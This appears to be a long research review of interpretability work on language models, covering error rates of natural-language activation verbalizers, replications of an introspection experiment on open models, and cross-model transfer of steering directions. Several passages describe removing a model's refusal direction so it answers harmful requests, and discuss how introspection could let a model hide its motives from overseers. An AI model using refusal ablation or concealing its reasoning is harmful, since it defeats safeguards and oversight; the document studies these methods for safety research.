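The usual reconstruction task can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Learning that it is horizontal rules out two options, but the other two point in opposite directions, so the best single guess has the same expected error as before. Lek and colleagues therefore trained the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description. On Gemma 3 12B, the share of unsupported claims fell from 77.8% to 60.8%, and the descriptions remained about as useful.

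None of these remedies directly checks claims about the model's inner state, which matter most for safety. Bazzani and Mossing's judge could compare a description with the text, but it had to ignore such claims because it couldn't verify them. A verbalizer could therefore become accurate about the text but remain unreliable about whether the model was "inventing a narrative". Readers might then trust it too much because they would see fewer obvious mistakes.

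### Error rates on open models and on Claude

The Qwen2.5-7B results do not show that about 93% of the claims about Fable 5.1 were false. The team that corrupted the starting summaries compared its results with Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about themes were accurate, as were 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Overall, 7.6% of claims from the best Qwen autoencoder in that experiment were accurate, even though its reconstruction score was higher, at 0.70 against 0.61. The two teams used different judges and texts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

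The studies also found different error trends during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat on Claude models. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, a Swiss open model, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The difference could come from the models, the training data or how each team counted errors, and the released versions aren't enough to determine which.

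Even the figures for Opus 4.6 don't give an error rate for Fable 5.1, which has its own autoencoder that outsiders have never examined. Anthropic could measure how often that autoencoder's output contains false claims about a text, and could test the claims about the model's internal state on a copy of the model with a planted behaviour.

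## If a developer's finding does not appear in an open model, what follows?

Outside researchers could get natural language autoencoders to produce informative descriptions on open models. A failure to reproduce a result is harder to interpret. If a developer reports an effect in its own model and a reviewer runs the same experiment on an open model and finds nothing, the developer may be wrong, the effect may be specific to the developer's model, or the reviewer may have missed it.

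In 2026, a finding from an Anthropic experiment on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal state, did not appear in an open model. Reliable introspection would be useful for safety because a model could report its motives and the gaps in its reasoning to its overseers, but it might also help the model hide them.

### The original experiment on Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Claude models an artificial internal state and asked them about it. To make a vector for dust, for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the vector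 to the model's residual stream while it read and answered this question.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept or something close to it, and did not use the word before reporting the thought. The last condition matters because steering can make a model write an out-of-place word, and the model can then infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then wrote "wait, that's odd".

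The experiment tested 50 concepts at four strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) and at layers throughout each model, with 50 trials for each combination of strength and layer. Opus 4.1 did best at a layer about two thirds of the way through, where it succeeded in about 20% of trials. Opus 4 did about as well, and most other Claude models did worse. Opus 4.1 never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors during unrelated questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, didn't make it say yes more often.

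The 20% rate comes from ten successes in 50 trials, so the true rate at that setting could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also tends to make a rate look higher than it is. But a reworded prompt gave 18% in another 50 trials, so the effect in Opus 4.1 seems real, though Lindsey stresses that it is highly unreliable.

### No successes in 400 trials

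In May 2026, an independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to test whether introspection is a general property of large post-trained models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers by the same four criteria. The repeat covered two concepts (love and text in capital letters), five injection strengths from 5 to 18, and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination. The researcher made the main injections at layer 84 of 126, two thirds of the way through the model, to match the relative depth that had worked in Claude.

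None of the 400 trials met all four criteria, and the 80 trials without an injection produced no false alarms. Llama wrote coherently at low strengths but didn't mention the concept, while at high strengths it mentioned the concept in nonsense, such as the word "caps" repeated dozens of times. Further trials at layers 70, 90 and 100, and at strengths close to where the output changed from coherent to nonsensical, also failed.

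A result of zero still leaves room for a low success rate. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 400 trials, the bound is 0.7%. This assumes that every trial had a fair chance of success, but an injection can be too weak to register or strong enough to garble the answer. If only one of the five strengths was suitable, only 80 trials count and the bound rises to 3.7%. If only one prompt version was suitable as well, 40 trials count and the bound is 7.2%.

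All these bounds are well below 20%. If the true success rate were 20%, the probability of 80 failures in a row would be less than 1 in 50 million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between Llama and Opus.

The formula also applies when a count of zero is reassuring. Zero false alarms in 80 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%, and zero in Anthropic's 100 trials with a rate of up to 3.0%.

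### The same model at earlier layers

The repeat most likely missed the effect because it injected the concepts in the wrong place. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, had already found the effect in the same Llama model. They injected 821 concepts, including all 50 of Lindsey's, at eight layers between 20 and 90. When they injected at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through the model, Llama reported a thought in 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. It reported a thought in 4.3% at layer 70 and named the right concept in 0.7% at layer 80. It gave no false alarms in 50 trials without an injection.

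The May repeat tested no layer below 70. If the success rate there was 0.7%, 80 suitable trials would produce no successes about 57% of the time, and even 400 would produce none about 6% of the time. The two studies are therefore compatible.

The strengths may also have been a problem. Lederman and Mahowald found too little detection at strengths of 3 to 6 and almost no coherent text at 11. If the May repeat measured strength in the same units, which is uncertain, only one of its five strengths (10) was in the useful range.

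The replication used the layer position that had worked in Claude, but Anthropic had found that position by searching. The search is part of the method, and the best layer it finds is specific to the model searched. A reviewer who copies a developer's settings instead of repeating the search can easily end up testing those settings rather than the method.

### Other possible explanations

The choice of concepts could also have mattered. Neither love nor capital letters is among the 50 words behind the 20% figure, although a capital-letters vector appears in one of Lindsey's hand-picked examples. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and found detection rates as different as 97% for trees and 0% for monuments. Testing the same two vectors hundreds of times therefore reveals little about other concepts. If two randomly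 chosen concepts both fail, then by the formula with n = 2, the effect could still work for up to 78% of concepts.

To save money, the researcher ran Llama with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. This rounding changes the activations slightly, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) never combines results from rounded and full-precision models. It is unclear whether rounding could remove the effect entirely. A fairly cheap check would be to round Gemma 3 27B, which shows the effect, and see whether the effect disappears.

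The injection code could also differ, since the repeat used a public tool and Anthropic probably used its own. A small coding error can turn a success into a failure. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated a different Anthropic study on Llama 3.1 8B and checked whether vectors for 171 emotions promoted the matching emotion words. At first only 9 did, below the pass mark of 20. The code had ignored versions of the words that begin with a space, and correcting this raised the count to 57.

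Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus, which may be much larger than 405 billion parameters. But the effect appears at lower rates in Gemma 3 27B and at other layers of the same Llama, so a model doesn't have to be larger than Llama to show it.

The researcher who repeated the experiment tentatively favoured differences in post-training as the explanation, particularly how Anthropic trains Claude's character. Post-training does seem to matter. In Anthropic's experiment, models that had only been through pretraining reported injections no more often when there was one than when there was none. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with public snapshots from each stage of training. It could tell whether there was an injection only after direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

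Anthropic's post-training isn't necessary for the basic effect, because OLMo, Gemma and Llama show it too, but that training might explain why Opus does better. Lindsey leaves open whether pretraining or post-training causes the differences between Claude models. A failed replication on Llama couldn't settle this, because Llama differs from Opus in both.

### How the measure decides what counts as a replication

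Lindsey counts successes out of all trials, but Lederman and Mahowald count them out of coherent answers only. Suppose 100 trials produce 40 coherent answers, and 5 of these report and name the right thought. The success rate is 5% by Lindsey's measure and 12.5% by Lederman and Mahowald's. Lederman and Mahowald also told their judge to be very lenient, so "cold" would count as a correct answer for "snow". By Lindsey's criteria, Llama's success rate at layer 30 is probably lower than 12.9%.

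A success also requires two abilities that may have different causes: detecting the injected thought and naming its concept. When the models reported a thought but named the wrong concept, their most common guess was "apple", which made up 21.3% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.8% of those from Qwen3-235B, the other model in the study. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen started to answer, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, at least for injections at later layers. They conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and that continued steering then pushes the right word into the answer. If so, requiring a model to name the concept partly measures how well steering works.

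Some of the detection may not be genuine either. At many layers, the steered models were about as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked about themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model. Even at one of its better layers, Qwen said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. That was still well below its rate for the real question, so Lederman and Mahowald think some introspection remains. Anthropic's question about penguins would not have revealed this bias, because it didn't resemble the injection prompt. Anthropic could test Claude with control questions that resemble the prompt more closely.

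In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that never reach a model's answer. They studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally denied any injection. The logit lens showed clear internal signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. With the standard prompt, the detection rate in the model's answers was 0.3%, so a reviewer who used only that prompt would have reported almost nothing. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the rate to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

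Macar and colleagues offer a mechanism for this suppression. In Gemma, some features promote the answer "no" by default, and an injection has to weaken them before the model will report it. Removing the direction behind the model's refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also led to a 7.3% false-alarm rate. This work isn't fully independent of the original experiment, since Lindsey is an author of both.

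A matching result in an open model can also mislead. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reports a 20% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B and describes it as exactly matching Anthropic's result. But that was the best of many settings, which averaged 3.3%. When the model had to choose between a statement that a thought had been injected and a statement that none had, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was better at judging how strong an injection was, with up to 70% accuracy on a four-point scale.

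| Test | Reported and correctly named the thought | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | About 20% | All trials |
| May 2026 repeat: Llama 3.1 405B, layer 84 | 0% | All trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B, layer 30 | 12.9% | Coherent answers |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B, layer 80 | 0.7% | Coherent answers |
| Macar and colleagues: Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | 4.6% | All trials |
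| Macar and colleagues: the same, without the refusal direction | 24.1% | All trials |
| Hahami and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, best setting | 20% | All trials |

Whether Anthropic's finding replicates depends on how it will be used. An overseer who plans to ask models about their internal states needs accurate answers, so a signal that fades before the final layer doesn't help. A researcher who wants to know whether open models have any such mechanism can count that signal as a success. Reviewers should choose their measure before running the test, because with this many options they could probably find one that gives the answer they expect.

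### Making a failed repeat informative

Ferrara also found no introspection, but did much more to show that the test could have detected it. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models, with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. In the largest experiment, which used two of the models and 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the answers scored 0.5007, where guessing would score 0.5. Ferrara calculated that any real advantage over guessing was smaller than 0.0015 on this scale, which is more useful than reporting no significant difference.

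Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report the alterations and gave it the same test. It correctly classified all 100 altered runs, which used directions it had not seen in training, and all 100 unaltered runs. In the two models from the largest experiment, a probe on the activations detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, even though the models' answers didn't reflect it.

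Even Ferrara's result is compatible with the positive ones. Ferrara altered activations in ways other than adding a concept vector, such as scaling them, and required the models to answer in a fixed data format. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, but not in the larger Qwen3-235B. One of Ferrara's models always gave the same yes-or-no answer but reported lower confidence on altered runs.

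The May repeat had no equivalent check. Running the same code on Gemma 3 27B, which has the effect, would have shown whether the code could detect it.

### Anthropic's features on Llama

In some replications, the effect appears but is less dependable than the original work suggested. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested two claims from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet: that sparse autoencoders produce features people can interpret, and that strengthening these features steers the model. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model advised walking to a grocery store. Strengthening a feature for transit infrastructure changed the advice to "Walk across the bridge".

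Ronge and colleagues used public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and reproduced basic feature extraction and steering. But the steering was fragile, because its effect depended on the layer, the strength and the context. Some features activated in unexpected ways, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that such methods often aren't reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

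Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so to draw conclusions about Anthropic's models they rely on universality, the idea that different models learn the same features. The strong form of this idea is that all models converge on the same building blocks. Ronge and colleagues adopt a weaker form, in which a model's features depend on its task, training data and architecture, and different models reach similar solutions under those constraints. On this basis, they consider their results "indicative, if not representative" of Anthropic's work.

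It is fair to use this assumption against Anthropic, since Anthropic's own publications include it, but it may not be enough. Outsiders don't know how similar Claude's training data and architecture are to Llama's. The fragility might also come from the autoencoder rather than the model. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and a smaller one might merge concepts that a larger one separates. Two models could therefore have the same features even if researchers used very different tools to find them in each.

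The study is good evidence that steering with autoencoder features is not reliable in general, but it is weaker evidence about Claude. A developer who relies on this kind of steering should show that it works on the deployed model across different steering strengths and contexts.

### Emotion vectors with the opposite effect

Hong's replication was more successful on most measures. Hong applied the method Anthropic had used to make emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Llama 3.1 8B, with 205,200 short stories covering 171 emotions. The vectors picked out the intended emotion in 9 of 12 scenarios that implied it without naming it. Their readings also changed sensibly with numbers. For example, the fear reading rose when a user reported taking a larger dose of Tylenol.

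For 139 of the 171 emotions, the vector's activation also correlated at least modestly with Llama's preferences among 64 activities. This part of Anthropic's finding seems to carry over quite well.

Steering, however, had opposite effects in the two models. In Claude, adding an emotion associated with preferred activities made the model like the steered activities more, with a correlation of 0.85 across emotions. In Llama, it made the model like them less, with a correlation of −0.962. The effect was also far smaller in Llama. Steering Claude towards bliss raised the activities' average rating by 212 points on a chess-style rating scale, while steering Llama towards contentment lowered it by 4.6. Llama's ratings covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, which explains only part of the gap.

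Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training and suggests that positive emotions make the model reject unsafe activities more strongly. That is possible, but the procedures also differed. Hong steered at a single layer, while Anthropic mentions "middle layers", which may mean several.

Hong counts nine of 11 checks as passed, although the report names only one failure. The count is misleading either way, because the failed check matters most if a developer wants to use the vectors to change behaviour. A reviewer who had tested only the readings would have reported a clear success.

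### What a success or a failure supports

The May repeat gave little reason to doubt Lindsey's result for Opus. It could count against the general idea that all large models with post-training can introspect, but Lindsey did not claim that. The successful repeats make the Opus result somewhat more credible because they show that Anthropic's set-up alone didn't create the effect, but they can't confirm the 20% rate.

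| Result on the open model | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The effect appears by the developer's own measure | The effect is not unique to the developer's model | How strong it is in the deployed model, and whether it has the same direction |
| The effect is partial, fragile or reversed | The developer should not assume that the effect is reliable or works the same way everywhere | Whether the deployed model has the same problem |
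| The effect is missing, and the reviewer has shown that the test could have found it | The effect is not general | Whether the developer's finding about its own model is correct |
| The effect is missing, with no such check | The effect is rare or absent at the settings the reviewer tried | Whether the open model shows it at other settings |

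## How far do results carry over between architectures, sizes and kinds of training?

In Claude Opus 4.1, the introspection effect was strongest about two thirds of the way through the model, whereas Llama 3.1 405B showed it much more clearly at about a quarter. An interpretability result often combines the claims that a model has some mechanism, that the mechanism is in certain layers, and that the model's behaviour depends on it. Whether the two models show the same finding depends on which of these claims have to match, and some carry over between models much better than others.

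### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

Trott lists five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another:

- function: the components do the same job
- position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth
- development: they appear at a similar point in training
- relation: they interact with other components in the same way
- configuration: they correspond to a similar geometric arrangement of weights or activations

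A reviewer who builds a new probe on each model and searches every layer only needs the same function to exist in each model, but a reviewer who copies a developer's layer number also relies on that function being at the same layer.

Some mechanisms are similar across models in several ways. For example, an induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Researchers have found these heads in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and after similar amounts of training, always working with a second kind of head.

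Trott tested position and development on a simpler case, heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. The test used Pythia, a family of open models released with snapshots from training. It covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random seeds. For every head in 16 snapshots of each version, Trott measured the average share of attention going to the preceding token.

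In all four sizes, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied more than their timing, especially between sizes.

These models learned from the same data, so they are about as alike as separate models can be. If a head's position varies even among them, a reviewer has little reason to expect it to match in two models from different companies. The consistent timing is less useful to an outsider, who rarely has training snapshots of a deployed model. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't prove what they do. The results on position changed when Trott defined the score differently.

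Steering shows the same pattern in larger models. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering can switch a model's output between English and Chinese in four model families, but that the most effective layers differ substantially between models. They also differ by direction, and switching from Chinese to English is generally easier and works at more layers.

### Moving an instrument between models

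Reviewers usually transfer only a method and build a new instrument on each model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tried to transfer the instruments themselves between 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model can be the source or the target, which gives 110 source-target pairs.

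For each pair, they gave both models the same prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token, usually halfway through the model. They then fitted a linear map that predicts the target's activation y from the source's activation x:

y ≈ xA + b

Here A is a table of numbers and b is a fixed offset. The fitting procedure, ridge regression, is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large entries in A. It uses no labels for which prompts are harmful or which answers are correct.

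Armstrong and colleagues next built a refusal direction in the source model by subtracting its average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. They passed this direction through the map and added the result to the target model's residual stream while the target answered harmless requests. If the direction works, the target refuses these requests. When they steered Llama 3.1 70B with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B and asked it to name three jobs in computer programming, it answered, "I can't help with that information."

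They measured success as recovery, the share of the target's own effect that the carried direction reproduces:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

E_0 is the refusal rate without steering, E_native is the rate when steering with a direction built on the target, and E_carried is the rate when steering with the direction from the source. If these were 2%, 72% and 37%, recovery would be (37 − 2)/(72 − 2), or 50%.

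They also transferred two tools that read a model without changing it. One scores possible answers by how strongly the model represents them as correct, and the other is a probe that distinguishes positive from negative film reviews. For the correctness tool, recovery is based on the gain in accuracy over the model's ordinary scoring of the answers, so it can be negative. The results depended mainly on the prompts used to fit the map.

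| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness, science questions (ARC) | Correctness, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts relevant to the instrument | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| 600 arithmetic problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise average recovery to 102%. The excess over 100% reflects slight noise in refusal rates at the one chosen steering strength, not an advantage of carried directions. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the effect is specific to the carried direction.

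With relevant prompts, model family and size made little difference to refusal steering. Recovery averaged 102% both within and across families. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B recovered 101% of the effect in Llama 3.1 70B, and one from the 70B model recovered 96% in the 1B model. Size did matter for the science questions, where the two smallest models were poor sources for some targets.

The averages hide some failures. Armstrong and colleagues also used the directions to remove refusal, so that a model answers harmful requests. In this test, relevant prompts raised average recovery from 71% to 82%, but lowered it to between 4% and 13% in Phi-3-mini. The cause seems to be that the researchers had scaled all activations to the same length, since Phi-3-mini's own direction also failed when they built it that way.

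Their study also provides some evidence about the method itself, apart from the map. Building a refusal direction directly on each model worked in 10 of the 11 models. The exception, Mistral-7B, refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with. In Qwen2.5-72B, the direction had no effect at any strength at a quarter or half of the model's depth, but at three quarters it made the model refuse every harmless prompt. Llama 3.1 8B did almost the opposite, refusing every harmless prompt at the two earlier depths and only 6% at three quarters.

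Other work is less encouraging about transfer between model families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) transferred a direction from Llama 3.2 1B to other models to stop them refusing harmful requests. The paper's own mapping technique succeeded on 84% to 89% of requests for two larger Llama models, but on only 20% to 29% for two small Qwen models. These are raw success rates, so they aren't directly comparable with recovery. The low Qwen rates may be partly due to this technique, because others in the same comparison reached 52% and 39% on those models.

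In 2026, Agarwal tested transferring steering directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports a win rate of 71.0% for the transferred directions, against a baseline of 65.7%, but Agarwal's data did not show a significant advantage for transfer. With only five models, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A map between models also can't help an outsider study a closed model, because fitting it requires activations from the target. Someone who has those activations could often skip the map and build the direction on the target itself. When Armstrong and colleagues did this for refusal, using the same 32 prompts, the direction recovered 97% of the full effect, compared with 103% for the one carried over by the map. Carrying a direction over saves more work when labels are scarce. The carried-over correctness direction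 for science questions worked about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions on the target.

### Why some maps fail

The arithmetic problems failed because a map can carry only the directions along which its training prompts vary. Suppose a source model's activations consisted of two numbers and its refusal direction were (3, 4), which has length 5. If only the first number varies across the training prompts, they provide no data on what the second corresponds to in the target. The map can then carry only (3, 0), which has length 3, so it covers 3/5 of the direction.

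Armstrong and colleagues call this share the coverage score, c. It runs from 0 to 1 and requires only the source's activations and the penalty from the regression. If the two models correspond linearly wherever the map has data, the angle θ between the direction one would expect to carry over and the target's own direction satisfies:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

The number κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. The map from ordinary questions covered the refusal direction with a score of 0.88. Even if κ is 1, that score allows an angle of up to 28 degrees. Adding the full set of relevant prompts raised the score to 0.995 and reduced the limit to about 6 degrees.

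The score also predicted results in practice. Refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But for a given map, it didn't predict which source would work best for which target. To choose a source, the researchers inserted mapped activations into the target and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised recovery from 54% to 67% without any relevant prompts.

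The prompts used to fit the map may need to match a direction's inputs in format as well as subject. The ordinary questions included 600 from the ARC science test, but the map recovered only 16% of the correctness gain on that test. The map was fitted on questions alone, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. A reviewer who wants to carry over a deception probe would therefore need prompts that resemble the situations in which the probe will run, including ones where the model might deceive someone.

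Three of the same researchers had earlier found that maps fitted in one domain don't work in others. Fitting each map on only one domain accounts for that failure. In the new study, a map fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variation in the target's activations there, but in the other eight domains it did worse, on average, than always guessing the domain's average activation. A single map fitted on all nine domains did about as well as the specialised maps.

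Coverage less clearly explains a failure that Syed reported in 2026. Syed transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families, and it changed the models' behaviour about as much as random directions did. Poor coverage doesn't explain why random directions had such strong effects, though it could explain why a transferred direction is weak. This failure looks more like the problem with GLM-5 and the bookshelf.

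Armstrong and colleagues tested directions for refusal, correctness and sentiment, which most chat models represent in some form. They did not try to transfer sparse autoencoder features or groups of components, which may need a different kind of map. Even a perfect map for the directions they tested would therefore not show that other findings carry over between models.

### Similar representations can have different uses

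Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which measures whether two models arrange the same problems in the same way, with the same ones close together and the same ones far apart:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per problem and the averages subtracted. A score of 1 means the two sets of activations are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

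Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The models' average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer.

The high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 when compared with each other, while trained models scored 0.612 in the same check. Much of the similarity could therefore come from the architecture and the input text rather than from anything the models learned. The size of the drop is also uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues used the same measure on ordinary questions and also found that similarity fell, but by a very different amount, from 0.84 halfway through the models to 0.76 at the final layer.

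Usama and Chang also tested whether the models used the information they shared. A probe for correct answers trained on one model was right 66% of the time on another, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant information from a model's activations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers. So the models represented something about correctness but apparently made little use of it.

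This is compatible with the good results for correctness directions that were carried over, because Armstrong and colleagues used those only to score answers, not to steer. Two models could both represent that a user is a doctor, but one might use this to decide how much medical detail to give and the other only to choose its tone. The same probe would work on both, but steering along its direction would have different effects. Something like this may have happened with QwQ and Qwen3, which reacted in opposite ways to reduced test awareness. A probe's success on a stand-in is therefore better evidence of what a model represents than of what the representation does.

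### Two kinds of attention

Models can also differ in how they divide work among their attention heads. For each token, a head uses three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to the tokens whose keys match best.

In multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, whereas in grouped-query attention several heads share one set, which saves memory when the model is running. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, has 28 query heads per layer and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

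Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the type of attention a model uses affects how easy the model is to study. The paper compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. It examines circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task, and counts how many attention heads must be switched off to cause 80% of the possible damage.

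| Task | Pythia (multi-head) | Qwen2.5 (grouped-query) |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which of two people receives an object | 2–5 heads | 1 head |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22–28 heads in the two larger models | 2–6 heads |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 50–135 heads | 1 head |

Venkatesh overstates the contrast by summarising it as one or two heads against tens to hundreds. Pythia needed up to five heads on the first task, and two of the Qwen models needed six on the second. The difference for factual recall is still very large.

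It is harder to say that attention type causes the difference, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Part of the gap may come from the counting method, since switching off one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for recalling facts was in the first layer, where damage might disrupt the processing of almost any text.

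Usama and Chang's results also fit poorly with the claim. They switched off attention heads one at a time in six small models and recorded the largest share of answers changed by removing any one head. They label two Qwen2.5 models as multi-head, but Venkatesh describes the whole family as grouped-query. With that correction, the grouped-query models range from 20% to 63% and the other two fall within that range, at 43% and 47%, so attention type doesn't separate the models on this measure.

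Venkatesh suggests that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than people assume, since most use grouped-query attention or something similar. That might be true for these three tasks, but Venkatesh leaves open whether it holds for the circuits behind deception or the pursuit of goals, which would matter more for a safety claim.

### Features that only one model has

Models can differ in what they represent. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for features that one model has and another lacks. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model.

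Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen's part of the feature dictionary. Steering with it turned censorship and pro-government statements on or off. Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. In another comparison, the researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

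A feature in the part of the dictionary reserved for one model may also exist in the other. In tests on artificial data where the exclusive concepts were known, the new design recovered more of them but usually also mislabeled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tried to transfer individual features to the other model with a separately trained linear map, and Claude rated how similarly the two models behaved when steered. Many features from the reserved parts received the lowest similarity rating, which suggests that they are specific to one model, or at least that a linear map can't transfer them.

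Shared concepts carried over better. The researchers made a steering vector for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in Llama and translated it through the shared part of the dictionary. The translated vector produced very similar behaviour in Qwen.

The crosscoder method worked on both pairs of models, but someone studying only Llama would have had no reason to expect Qwen's censorship feature. A hidden fault in a deployed model may be just as specific to that model.

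### Do open models do what Claude does?

Outside researchers have looked in open models for some of the many mechanisms Anthropic has described in Claude. Anthropic's attribution graph is a tool that traces which features influence one another on the way to an output. In a joint report, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, rebuilt the tool for small open models. They reproduced many of the original findings, but the behaviours they could study were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

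Claude keeps track of how many characters have passed since the last line break, which helps it continue text with a fixed line width. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the work behind this finding on several families of open models, and its results show how much the choice of stand-in matters. It split 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted a line break in the right place.

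Accuracy was 12% to 20% for the GPT-2 models but 64% for Pythia-410M, although the largest GPT-2 model is several times bigger. It was 71% to 78% for the Gemma 2 models and 61% to 68% for Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. T-Tech suspects that the difference depends more on the composition and formatting of the training data than on size. Size still mattered within families, since accuracy was only 36% for Pythia-160M and 39% for the smallest Qwen3 model.

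A probe could recover the character count from the activations of most of these models, but the layer where it worked best ranged from the third to the eighteenth. In Claude, the signal had peaked in very early layers. The probe's scores also predicted behaviour poorly. It scored 0.74 on Pythia-160M and 0.72 on Pythia-410M (1 is perfect), although the larger model was far better at placing line breaks.

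The other finding is evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhymes. Anthropic gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found features for "rabbit" active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing the features there changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. In a test on 25 poems, adding the features of a different word made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. This matters for safety because a model might also plan other things without writing them down.

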